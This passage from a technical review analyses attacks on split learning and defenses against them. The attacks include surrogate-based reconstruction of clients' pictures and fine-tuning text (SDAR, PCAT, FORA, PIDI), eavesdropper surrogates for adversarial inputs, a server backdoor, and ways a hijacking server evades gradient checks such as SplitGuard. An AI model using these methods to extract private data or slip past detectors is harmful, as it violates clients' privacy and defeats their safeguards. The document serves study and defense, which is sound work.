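The first term trains r to decode the surrogate's embeddings. The second, weighted by λ₂ = 0.00001, trains it to turn the client's embeddings into images that a second discriminator, D₂, classifies as real.

### Results on deeper and narrower clients

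Zhu and colleagues tested SDAR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10, which has somewhat larger photographs in ten classes. The server started with as many labeled pictures as the client, from the same dataset but with no overlap. The networks were ResNet-20 and PlainNet-20, the same design without residual connections. The client held between 9 and 15 of the 20 layers, or 11 to 46 percent of the parameters. That leaves much more to imitate than in the PCAT and *Dullahan* experiments, where the client held at most a few percent of the parameters in the networks examined earlier.

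The table gives the mean squared error of the recovered CIFAR-10 pictures for ResNet-20, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Layers held by the client | UnSplit | PCAT | SDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0667 | 0.0237 | 0.0084 |
| 11 | 0.0673 | 0.0337 | 0.0118 |
| 13 | 0.0679 | 0.0382 | 0.0140 |
| 15 | 0.0663 | 0.0568 | 0.0212 |

A uniform gray rectangle has an error of about 0.06 on CIFAR-10. Compared with that baseline, UnSplit, which starts its search from uniform gray, recovered essentially nothing at any depth, and PCAT recovered very little at the deepest split. SDAR's error at that split was about a third of the gray rectangle's, and its reconstructed pictures were recognizable.

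For both PCAT and SDAR, error increases most between 13 and 15 layers. With ResNet-20's usual dimensions, the embedding also shrinks at that point, from 8,192 numbers to 4,096. Some of the increase may come from the smaller embedding and would occur even with a perfect copy of the client network. A decoder trained on the client's own picture–embedding pairs would show how much error remains without a surrogate.

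Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the method at the deepest split. Removing D raised the error from 0.0212 to 0.0579, close to the error of the gray rectangle. Removing D₂ raised it only to 0.0234, and removing the labels from the discriminators and decoder raised it only to 0.0229. Five runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 0.0019, so these last two increases are barely distinguishable from noise.

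These results are strong evidence that matching the distribution repairs a surrogate trained on labels. They are weaker evidence that the label loss repairs a surrogate trained to match the distribution, because Zhu and colleagues did not train one with D but without the label loss. When they gave the client every convolutional layer, leaving the server only 650 parameters, SDAR's error continued to fall as training went on. With so little of f_s left, that improvement may have come mostly from D.

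The method needs fewer pictures than the main setup uses. When the server had 5 percent as many pictures as the client, the error at the deepest split was 0.0297. On CIFAR-100, removing 10 of the 100 classes from the server's pictures raised that error from 0.0220 to 0.0329. But the pictures must be labeled, and their classes must be among the client's, so a server can't use CIFAR-100 to attack a CIFAR-10 client as Fan and colleagues' server could.

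Knowing the client's exact architecture also seemed to matter little. In the test where the server didn't know it, the surrogate was the client's network without the residual connections, and the error at the deepest split was 0.0258. This surrogate still had the right number of layers and the right widths, which a server with no knowledge of the architecture would have to guess.

Zhu and colleagues report no direct measure of the surrogate's fidelity, such as the distance or KL divergence between f_c and g on the same pictures, or the recombined accuracy. The recovered pictures are decent indirect evidence of fidelity. The server trains the decoder mainly on the surrogate's embeddings, and the decoder wouldn't work on the client's if the two networks arranged their embeddings very differently. D₂ also adapts the decoder to the client's embeddings, which could in principle compensate for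 a poor surrogate, but removing D₂ made little difference.

The survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, describes another attack, MAERA, that adds a discriminator for the same reason. MAERA's developers argue that a surrogate can learn the right function while its embeddings remain too far from the client's for good reconstruction. MAERA trains its surrogate after split training has converged, so the client is no longer changing.

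### When the last network is private too

In the U-shaped arrangement, the server has to train a surrogate of the last network f_l along with g. This brings back an ambiguity that a fixed f_s and known labels had removed. Suppose the client's embedding is a single number that is positive for cats and negative for dogs. The surrogate g could reverse the sign, and the surrogate of f_l could learn to call negative numbers cats. The server's own pictures would all get the right labels, and g's embeddings could have the same distribution as the client's. But if the server ran the client's embeddings through its surrogate of f_l, every label would be wrong.

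Zhu and colleagues found that the copy of f_l did tend to go wrong, which they attribute to overfitting. Their remedy is to replace each of the server's labels with a random one during training, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4 depending on the dataset. Without this, label accuracy dropped sharply, in the worst case almost to zero, which is below random guessing. Overfitting alone should only bring accuracy down toward the level of random guessing, so an accuracy near zero looks more like a consistent swap of classes, as in the example.

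PCAT's results in the same tests also suggest this. With PlainNet-20 on CIFAR-10, at the shallowest split, PCAT inferred 42 percent of labels correctly on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 46 points. Given that spread, some runs almost certainly got nearly every label right and others nearly every label wrong. SDAR averaged 98 percent in that setting, with a standard deviation of half a point.

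At the deepest split with ResNet-20, SDAR inferred 98.7 percent of the labels on CIFAR-10, 73.8 percent on CIFAR-100 and 37.2 percent on Tiny ImageNet, while PCAT inferred 15.5, 2.3 and 1.0 percent. The recovered CIFAR-10 images were only slightly worse than in the two-part arrangement, with an error of 0.0247.

These label accuracies measure the surrogate of f_l, because the server computes them from the client's real embeddings. f_s was also trained on these pictures, so the figures can't be compared with accuracy on new pictures. The server may do somewhat worse in practice. For each dataset, Zhu and colleagues chose the combination of λ₁ and share of random labels that performed best, and they restarted a few U-shaped runs that failed to converge. They point out that a server can run several versions and keep all the results, but it would then have to pick the best one without seeing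 the client's pictures or labels.

### A surrogate built from intercepted embeddings

*Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (Rossolini and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who, unlike Zhu and colleagues' server, which has f_s, has neither half of the deployed model. The attacker can read what passes between the client, an edge device such as a sensor, and the server in the cloud. The attacker wants a surrogate for the whole model in order to prepare inputs that the real model will misclassify.

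An intercepted embedding arrives as one long list of numbers, with nothing to indicate how many maps it contains or how wide they are. The attacker can work this out from statistics. Each map is stored row by row, so the number directly below a given one comes exactly one row later in the list. Neighboring positions in a map tend to vary together, which produces a regular pattern in the covariances between positions. Rossolini and colleagues average each row of the covariance matrix to get values μᵢ, then compute

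R(k) = Σᵢ μᵢ μᵢ₊ₖ

for each shift k. The highest peak gives the width. If a list of 8,192 numbers has its peak at k = 8 and the maps are square, each map has 64 numbers and there are 128 maps. With 512 intercepted embeddings, this gave the correct width for every network and split they show, while small batches gave noisier curves. For pictures that aren't square, the attacker also needs to know their proportions.

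The surrogate starts as an ordinary image classifier, in these tests a VGG16 with random weights, divided into a front part g_e and a back part g_c. The attacker inserts a few layers at the division so that the front part's output has the same shape as the intercepted embeddings, and a few more to convert it back for the rest of the network. Training then minimizes, over the attacker's pictures,

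L = α‖f_c(x) − g_e(x)‖² + β D_KL(F(x)‖G(x)),

where F(x) and G(x) are the class probabilities from the real model and the surrogate, and both weights are 0.5. The KL divergence has the original first. If the attacker can see only the real model's top class, cross-entropy with that class replaces the KL term. If it can't see any output, it uses the true labels.

The same x appears on both sides of each comparison, so the attacker must know which picture produced each embedding. A split-learning server lacks this paired data. Rossolini and colleagues give the example of a customer who submits pictures to the service and reads the resulting embeddings. Someone who only taps other people's traffic would have embeddings without pictures and couldn't compute the first term. The attacker here is therefore closer to the one in He and colleagues' experiments who could query the client.

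They trained the surrogate on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10's test set and drew the pictures for testing the attacks from the other 5,000. The targets were a MobileNetV2, a ResNet56 and a VGG16. The table shows the percentage of misleading inputs that succeeded for one attack method, with the same limit on how much each picture could change. The attacks could also query the real model up to 100 times per picture.

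| Target | True labels only | Model's probabilities only | True labels and embeddings | Probabilities and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 87.0 | 89.1 |
| ResNet56 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 95.7 | 96.7 |
| VGG16 | 65.6 | 63.4 | 88.2 | 89.2 |

Embeddings helped the attacker far more than the model's output probabilities did. An attacker with embeddings and true labels did better on every target than one who saw all the probabilities but no embeddings. This makes sense with only 5,000 training pictures, because ten probabilities per picture carry much less information than thousands of numbers from inside the network.

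The percentages all fit a test on 92 or 93 pictures per target, so a difference of one or two points is only one or two pictures. The gain from embeddings is much larger, and it also appeared when the attacker prepared the inputs on the surrogate without querying the real model. In one such test, success rose from 61 to 96 percent.

Rossolini and colleagues don't report a direct measure of fidelity on the test pictures, although their training loss contains two suitable ones, the squared error between embeddings and the KL divergence between predictions. They report the surrogate's accuracy on ordinary pictures and find that, for a given target split, more accurate surrogates produce inputs that transfer better. An attacker who doesn't know where the target is split can therefore try several split points in the surrogate and keep the most accurate version.

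The correlation does not show why the embeddings help. They may make the surrogate a closer copy of the client's model, or they may make it a better classifier, as extra training images would. One could test this by training a surrogate without embeddings on more images until it was equally accurate, then comparing the attack success rates. When the division points were mismatched, with a deep client part and a very shallow front part in the surrogate, training on the embeddings made the attack less successful than ignoring them.

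### What changes when the input is text

A large language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of similar blocks. When the model is split, the client sends the server one vector per token. The looked-up vectors are also called embeddings, but here the word means the vectors the client sends. Most of the model's parameters are in the middle blocks, so the client usually keeps a few blocks at each end. In one arrangement for LLaMA2-7B, an open model with 32 blocks, the client holds the first two and the last two.

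This U-shaped arrangement matters more for text than for pictures because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a client that sent its labels to the server would be sending the text itself. A language model learns to predict the next token, so the label at each position is the token that follows. For "The patient has diabetes", the labels are "patient", "has" and "diabetes".

The bigger change is that the client fine-tunes pretrained weights, which are public or belong to the server, instead of training a model from scratch on private data. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses those weights as the surrogate, so the server doesn't have to train a copy of the client's first layers. The server runs its own text through the pretrained version of those layers and trains a decoder to recover the text from the resulting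 embeddings. It then applies the decoder to the embeddings the client sends.

This avoids most of the ambiguities described earlier. Because the client's layers began as the same network, the pretrained layers already match their coordinate order and signs, and roughly match their scale. The server doesn't need labels, a discriminator or a random start. The remaining difference comes from fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues call it the fine-tuning gap.

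They assume that this gap is small and call the assumption "not-too-far". Many clients fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A with an inner dimension of 8 have only 65,536 between them. This limits the rank of the change but not its size, so whether the client's layers stay close to the original has to be measured.

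Researchers also mean different things by "close". Liu and colleagues describe the assumption as closeness of the weights. Chen and colleagues' own version concerns the layers' outputs, and they extend it to any client whose output is compatible with the server's pretrained layers, even if its structure is different. The stitching experiments give reason to doubt that extension, since later layers can work well with features quite unlike the ones they were trained on. The assumption is safer for a client that started from the pretrained weights and hasn't trained for long.

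Chen and colleagues trained their clients only briefly, using LoRA with two texts per step for at most 600 steps, so each client saw no more than 1,200 texts. A client with far more data, or one that updated all its weights, might move further. Chen and colleagues also compared language models with image models and concluded that the assumption may hold only for language. Pretrained layers are still a useful starting point elsewhere. Liu and colleagues describe a membership attack (one that tests whether a record was in the training data) in which the server puts a pretrained feature extractor in the client's place, attaches f_s and fine-tunes the extractor on its own data.

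### Exact text from an inexact copy

Chen and colleagues' main measures, ROUGE-L and Meteor, compare the recovered text with the original. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order. These scores test the surrogate only through the text it helps decode, and errors in a surrogate show less in recovered text than in recovered pictures.

A recovered token is either right or wrong, unlike a pixel, which can be slightly off. Suppose the server knows the earlier tokens and picks the token whose surrogate embedding is nearest to the embedding it received. If the surrogate's embedding of the correct token is off by ε, the server still picks that token as long as every other token's surrogate embedding is more than 2ε from the correct token's. For instance, if the closest alternative is at a distance of 1, any error below 0.5 gives the right token,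 so surrogates with errors of 0.01 and 0.4 would both recover the text perfectly. A high recovery score therefore puts only a loose limit on the fine-tuning gap.

*From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) shows a second problem with judging a surrogate by the attack's results. It studies split language models in use after fine-tuning, when the server receives no gradients. The server has the whole pretrained model, the fine-tuned middle layers and, in the tests, 50 sample texts. It uses the pretrained first layers as a surrogate of f_c to recover the prompt, and the pretrained last layers as a surrogate of f_l to estimate the response. The attack, PIDI, then refines its estimate of the text in short stretches.

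The table compares PIDI with a version of BiSR, Chen and colleagues' method, that omits the part that needs gradients. The score combines how well each method recovers prompts and responses, and higher is better. Fin, Med and Dolly are the datasets.

| Model | Fin, BiSR | Fin, PIDI | Med, BiSR | Med, PIDI | Dolly, BiSR | Dolly, PIDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.665 | 0.868 | 0.851 | 0.901 | 0.483 | 0.876 |
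| Llama3-8B | 0.610 | 0.883 | 0.546 | 0.881 | 0.323 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.546 | 0.892 | 0.706 | 0.801 | 0.667 | 0.985 |

Both attacks use the same pretrained first layers in place of f_c, so PIDI's higher scores can't come from a better copy of the client network. For Llama3-8B on Dolly, adding the estimate from the pretrained last layers raised the score from 0.323 to 0.775. Refining the text in stretches, instead of all at once, raised it to 0.934. The surrogate was the same in all three cases, so the score alone doesn't show how faithful it is.

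Gu and colleagues judge the attack by the text it recovers. Researchers who have both the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of the client's layers could easily compare them directly. They could run the same text through each version and report the squared error between the embeddings at every token. They could also attach the pretrained first layers to the rest of the fine-tuned model and calculate the KL divergence between the combined model's next-token probabilities and those of the full fine-tuned model. KL divergence suits this comparison well because a language model already outputs a probability distribution.

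The result would need a different baseline from the one used for image classifiers. An untrained surrogate on CIFAR-10 has an accuracy of about 10 percent, so most of a good surrogate's accuracy comes from the attack. Here the surrogate is already an excellent language model before the attack. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the average prediction loss from 2.5 to 2.0 nats per token, and putting the pretrained first layers back raises it to 2.05. The resulting model keeps 90 percent of the gain, although the server has learned nothing about the client's private update. This gain comes from the other layers, and the result shows only that the changes to the client's first layers had little effect on the loss. The pretrained layers are good enough for a server that wants to read the client's text, but a server that wants the update itself would still have to learn how the fine-tuned layers differ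 from them.

Researchers were still using the pretrained layers in this way in October 2026. *CommuteProp* (2026), a training method for split language models with slow connections, includes a privacy test in which the attacker trains its decoder on embeddings from the pretrained first layers. The defense in that test is meant to break the "not-too-far" assumption by training the client's layers away from their public pretrained weights before the real fine-tuning begins.

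## What protective measures do to the copy

The *CommuteProp* defense is designed to make the server's copy inaccurate. Most other defenses for split learning are designed to stop the server from recovering the client's pictures, and they can do this without making the client network harder to copy. A defense can also seem to work against copying only because it has damaged the model the server is copying.

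Gao and Zhang tested three measures against PCAT. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy in percent, first without the measure and then with it at its strongest setting. The shortfall is the original model's accuracy minus the surrogate's, in percentage points.

| Measure and dataset | Original model | Surrogate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation, MNIST | 99.00 → 94.33 | 98.01 → 92.55 | 0.99 → 1.78 |
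| Distance correlation, CIFAR-10 | 93.20 → 62.61 | 82.77 → 55.13 | 10.43 → 7.48 |
| Noise on gradients, MNIST | 99.00 → 84.71 | 97.31 → 80.84 | 1.69 → 3.87 |
| Noise on gradients, CIFAR-10 | 93.20 → 73.17 | 86.50 → 68.34 | 6.70 → 4.83 |
| Noise on embeddings, Tiny ImageNet | 80.28 → 80.07 | 74.52 → 79.45 | 5.76 → 0.62 |

### Training the client to hide its inputs

Distance correlation measures how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other. It compares the distances between pictures with the distances between their embeddings, and with unlimited data it is zero only if the two are independent. In NoPeek, a defense built on this measure, the client and server minimize

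L = α DCOR(x, f_c(x)) + (1 − α) TaskLoss(y, f_s(f_c(x))),

so a larger α puts more weight on hiding the picture and less on classifying it.

On CIFAR-10, the strongest setting lowered the original model's accuracy by 30.6 points and the surrogate's by 27.6. The remaining gap between the two ranged from 7.5 to 14.2 points and was widest at α = 0.2, where the original model had already fallen to 78.64 percent. Gao and Zhang describe the gap as very small, but the range they give, 0.99 to 3.57 points, covers only MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.4, the protected model scored 68.04 percent, less than the 74.16 percent that a complete VGG16 reached when trained only on the server's 2,500 pictures, so the server would have little reason to steal it.

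PCAT survives because its surrogate learns from f_s, not from the embeddings, and f_s still has to classify whatever the client sends.

FORA learns from the embeddings, and distance correlation affected it more. At the second CIFAR-10 split, α = 0.8 lowered the structural similarity of its recovered pictures from 0.830 to 0.563. The pictures lost much of their color but kept their outlines. The client's accuracy fell only from 71.25 to 69.72 percent, a far smaller drop than in the PCAT tests, which used the same formula. The networks and splits differ, and the relative sizes of the two losses may differ too, so the same α can have quite different effects in two papers.

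The lower similarity doesn't show that FORA's surrogate got worse. If the client network learns to discard color, a perfect copy will too, and no decoder can restore the color.

### Noise on the embeddings

The last row of the table is unusual because the surrogate became more accurate each time Gao and Zhang increased the noise on the embeddings. By the time the noise's standard deviation had risen from 0 to 0.5, the surrogate was almost as accurate as the original model, even though the error in the recovered pictures had grown tenfold, from 0.0362 to 0.3690.

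The paper's explanation is that noise slows the original model's convergence, which lets the surrogate catch up. The original model's final accuracy hardly changed, so the noise can at most have delayed it, and the paper gives no training curves for this test that would show whether it did. But if slowing the original model were enough to help the surrogate, noise on the gradients should have helped as well. Instead, it more than doubled the surrogate's shortfall on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the shortfall first grew from 6.70 to 9.03 points and shrank only at the strongest setting.

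 A more likely explanation is that noise makes the server network more tolerant. To classify noisy embeddings, f_s has to give the right answer throughout a region around each one, and a surrogate then only has to land somewhere in that region. For small noise with standard deviation σ, training on noisy embeddings adds roughly

(σ²/2) tr(H)

to the average loss, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the embedding. Training therefore favors server networks whose loss curves less sharply around the client's embeddings. This doesn't make every error of the same size harmless. Noise with σ = 0.5 on 10,000 coordinates has a typical length of 50, but only about 0.5 of it lies along any one direction, and a surrogate's error may lie mostly along a direction that matters.

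Training the surrogate through the finished f_s would help separate the two explanations. The surrogate would not have to keep up with a changing f_s, so if noise still helped, tolerance would be the better explanation. The higher accuracy would then be weak evidence of fidelity, since a tolerant f_s is more likely to give accurate outputs from a poor copy's embeddings.

Noise also gives the KL divergence between raw embeddings a finite value. If both networks add independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every coordinate, the KL for one picture becomes

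‖f_c(x) − g(x)‖² / (2σ²).

When Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to both networks' outputs, the KL divergence between them can be computed without a softmax. But this divergence is proportional to 1/σ², so raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 divides it by 25 even if neither network changes. A lower KL under stronger noise is therefore not evidence of a better copy.

FORA trains on the noisy embeddings, so noise could plausibly spoil its surrogate. At the second CIFAR-10 split, the structural similarity of its reconstructed pictures fell from 0.830 without a defense to 0.640, 0.583 and 0.394 at noise scales of 1, 2 and 5. The strongest noise lowered the client's accuracy by less than a point, and the weakest raised it by about three points. On CelebA, noise at scale 2 lowered the similarity from 0.476 to 0.140 without hurting accuracy. Noise therefore protects the pictures with little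 loss of accuracy, although the CIFAR-10 similarity of 0.394 is still above the 0.3 threshold for recognizable pictures.

Here too, the decoder receives noisy embeddings, so it would produce worse pictures even with a perfect surrogate. A researcher could check the surrogate separately by comparing its output with the client network's output before noise is added, but the FORA tests don't include this comparison. The FORA paper also suggests designing noise specifically to increase the mismatch between client and surrogate, but doesn't test the idea.

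### Noise during training

*Dullahan* tests a different protective measure, adding Gaussian noise to the client's training images. At the stronger of two settings, accuracy fell from 81.30 to 74.30 percent for ResNet-50, from 83.00 to 77.01 for ResNeXt-50 and from 83.80 to 77.37 for VGG16. The backdoor's success rate rose from 75.4 to 83.3 percent for ResNet-50, but fell from 79.4 to 68.5 for ResNeXt-50 and from 81.4 to 77.8 for VGG16. On average, the noise reduced the client's accuracy by 6.5 points and the backdoor's success rate by 2.2.

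The paper doesn't remeasure the surrogate's KL divergence or recombined accuracy under noise. The attack had already worked with a poor surrogate, so we can't tell from its continued success whether the noise made the surrogate worse.

Differential privacy adds noise for a more formal purpose. It limits how much one person's record can affect the result of training. If A is the training procedure, and D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, then for every set S of possible results,

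P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(A(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller privacy budget, ε, requires more noise. Differential privacy also limits the KL divergence between the results of training with and without a given record to at most ε nats. This bound compares two training runs, rather than a client network and its copy. A surrogate needs to learn how f_c treats pictures in general, which differential privacy isn't designed to hide.

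In the PCAT tests, the client adds noise to the gradients it gets from the server. Gao and Zhang label the noise setting σ, the usual symbol for standard deviation, but it behaves like a differential privacy budget because infinity means no noise and smaller values lower the accuracy. Their smallest value is 50. If it is a budget, changing one record could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large for a useful privacy guarantee.

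The lowest budget in the FORA tests was 1, where the factor is only 2.7. At that budget, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 69.68 to 61.17 percent, but the recovered pictures still had a similarity of 0.582, compared with 0.823 without noise. The noise affects how the client updates its weights, but the client still sends an exact embedding of each picture, and FORA learns from those embeddings.

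### Catching a server that interferes

A client can also inspect the gradients it receives. With SplitGuard, it occasionally sends a batch with deliberately false labels. An honest server's gradients for that batch differ in length and direction from the usual ones, because the model's predictions don't match the false labels. A server that is hijacking the client ignores the labels, so its gradients hardly change.

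*Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, by Fu, Ma and colleagues, points out two weaknesses of using false labels. The labels also train an honest server's layers, which lowers accuracy. And a dishonest server that trains a genuine classifier on the side can recognize the false labels and respond to them as an honest server would.

Gradients Scrutinizer detects hijacking without sending anything false. In honest training, pictures with the same label tend to produce similar gradients. Suppose a model gives each of three classes a probability of 1/3. The gradient at its scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, so it is (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3) for a picture of the first class and (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) for one of the second. Gradients for two pictures of the same class have a cosine similarity of 1, while those for pictures of different classes have a similarity of −0.5. The gradients change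 on their way back through f_s, but they usually keep some of this pattern. A hijacking loss doesn't produce the pattern because it doesn't depend on the label. The client computes a score from how much more similar gradients are within a class than between classes, and stops training if the score is too low.

Fu and colleagues report that this method detects the original hijacking attack, the version that evades SplitGuard, and four further attempts at evasion. It also detected the hijacking server in the FORA tests.

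Gradient tests cannot detect a server that only records what the client sends. In PCAT, FORA, SDAR and *Dullahan*, the client receives the same gradients whether or not the server is building a copy. SLADV, however, adds a term to the honest gradient. A client may be able to detect a large term, but a small one would be harder to notice. *Dullahan*'s server alters its layers only after training, so *Dullahan* recommends that clients also examine the finished server network.

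### Sending less information

LightSplit, the 2026 defense by Cihangiroglu and colleagues, compresses the embedding with a fixed random d × k matrix R that has orthonormal columns. For an embedding z with d numbers, the client sends only the k numbers Rᵀz. The server knows R and restores the original size either by computing RRᵀz or by using a small network that it trains.

For an embedding chosen independently of R, the average squared length that survives is

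E‖Rᵀz‖² = (k/d)‖z‖².

With d = 4,096 and k = 512, that is one eighth. Distances between embeddings shrink by roughly the same factor, so classes that were far apart stay relatively far apart. But the client network trains with R in place, so it can learn to put more of the useful information into the part that R preserves. An optional loss pulls embeddings of the same class toward their average, to remove details that distinguish one cat from another.

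Cihangiroglu and colleagues tested the design against SDAR, FORA and UnSplit:

- **SDAR.** With eightfold compression, structural similarity fell from 0.832 to 0.524. A little of the extra loss lowered it to 0.374, but ten times as much gave 0.527, so more was not consistently better. With 32-fold compression and no extra loss, it was about 0.35.
- **FORA.** A perceptual measure of error rose from 0.467 to 0.628 with eightfold compression. The undefended attack was already giving strange results in these tests, possibly inverted pictures, which makes the change hard to interpret. The error rose by a much larger factor, up to 7.2, for decoders trained on the client's true picture–embedding pairs. Those decoders need no surrogate, so the compressed embeddings must reveal less about the pictures however good the server's copy is.
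- **UnSplit.** The recovered pictures were completely black, and the error was identical for every compression ratio and for five further random matrices. The attack evidently collapsed to the same blank answer each time. This shows that it failed, but not how much information the compression removed.

For five clients training on CIFAR-10, 32-fold compression reduced traffic from 152.6 to 4.8 gigabytes. The drop in accuracy relative to the undefended model depends on the task. It was 0.5 to 1.8 percent on Fashion-MNIST, 3.2 to 6.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 to 13.7 percent on CIFAR-100, so the paper's general claim that the model keeps more than 95 percent of its accuracy is too strong. In one setup where each client keeps its own first layers, a moderate amount of the extra training loss reduced accuracy by between a third and 70 percent.

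The main results measure picture recovery, not how well the surrogate imitates the client. A defense could make pictures harder to recover while making the client easier to imitate. A server trying to replace the client only has to imitate Rᵀf_c(x), because f_s never receives the rest, so it has 512 numbers to match instead of 4,096. The effect of the extra loss is less predictable. It leaves fewer details to imitate, but it also moves more of the classification into the client's layers, where a server with few labeled pictures would have to relearn it. The paper doesn't include a test against PCAT, which would show which effect is larger.

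Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, combine three steps for split inference. The client first divides each picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into 64 frequency components, and removes the strongest low-frequency ones, which carry most of what people see. It then trains its layers with a loss that pulls the embeddings of different pictures together. Finally, it adds Gaussian noise with the scale

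σ = det(JᵀJ)^(1/2d) / (e^F √(2πe)),

where J describes how the embedding changes with each of the d input values, and F is the permitted leakage. Lowering F by 1 makes the noise about 2.7 times as large.

A client network could drown out a fixed amount of noise by making its embeddings larger, but here doubling the embeddings doubles J and therefore the noise. However, the formula would add no noise if the client network passed on half of the picture perfectly and ignored the other half, because the determinant would be zero.

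On CIFAR-10, the main setting kept 54 of the 64 components and gave 73.29 percent accuracy with a reconstruction error of 0.0843. Keeping 41 lowered accuracy to 69.05 percent and raised the error to 0.1497. With 18, accuracy fell to chance and the error rose to 0.2492, roughly three times that of the main setting and about what a plain gray picture would get on the paper's scale. Without the noise step, the error was 0.0826, so the formal guarantee added little measured protection. Processing a CelebA picture on the client took 6.64 milliseconds, compared with 0.26 for the client's layers alone.

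Deng and colleagues tested one attack, a network trained to turn embeddings back into pictures. Their threat model allows the attacker to have a surrogate and its parameters from the start, so the experiments don't measure how hard the client network is to copy. This assumption makes sense for a defense that protects pictures, because such a defense shouldn't depend on the server having a bad copy.

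### What cryptography hides

Ordinary encryption of the connection stops the eavesdropper in Rossolini and colleagues' attack from reading other people's embeddings. It doesn't stop the server, which has to decrypt the embeddings to use them.

Homomorphic encryption lets the server compute on embeddings without decrypting them, which would deprive FORA and SDAR of the data they try to match. But it is slow, and *Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) discusses an earlier design that leaves the server with only a single layer. If the server can read its own weights, it can still put a surrogate in front of that layer and train the surrogate on labeled pictures, though a single layer would give it little guidance.

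*Split Happens* instead uses function secret sharing with two servers. The client adds a random mask to the embedding and sends the result to both servers. Each server holds a share of the function to compute, and neither share reveals the function. Each server computes its part, and the client adds the two answers and runs the last layer itself.

To mask an embedding value, the client adds a random number to it. Suppose both are whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the client keeps only the last two digits of the sum. A mask of 55 then turns 7 into 62. Any other value could also have become 62 with a different mask, and all the masks are equally likely, so someone who sees only 62 learns nothing about the original value.

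Khan and colleagues argue that this protection stops PCAT and FORA because the server never receives the real embeddings, but they don't run either attack. The argument is reasonable for FORA, but PCAT doesn't need the embeddings to train its surrogate. PCAT should fail because neither server has a complete f_s to train through, which the security analysis doesn't examine. The protection also depends on the two servers not pooling what they hold.

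| Protection | What it hides | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | embeddings, from eavesdroppers | embeddings and f_s, to the server |
| Homomorphic encryption of embeddings | embeddings, from the server | f_s, if the server can read its weights |
| Function secret sharing | embeddings and f_s, from either server alone | both, if the servers collude |

The protection slows training and lowers accuracy. Across two small networks and three datasets, protected training took about 120 to 1,040 times as long as unprotected U-shaped training. The smaller network's accuracy fell only from 99.30 to 97.21 percent on MNIST, but from 65.79 to 45.78 percent on CIFAR-10. An older system that protects the entire network with secret sharing reached 65.57 percent on CIFAR-10, though it took about four times as long to train, so secret sharing itself doesn't have to reduce accuracy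 by 20 points.

f_s must also stay protected after training. Running a secret-shared model takes a lot of computing resources, so the two servers might combine their shares once training ends and run the finished layers normally. Anyone holding the combined network could then train a PCAT surrogate through it with a few labeled pictures, without seeing any of the client's embeddings.
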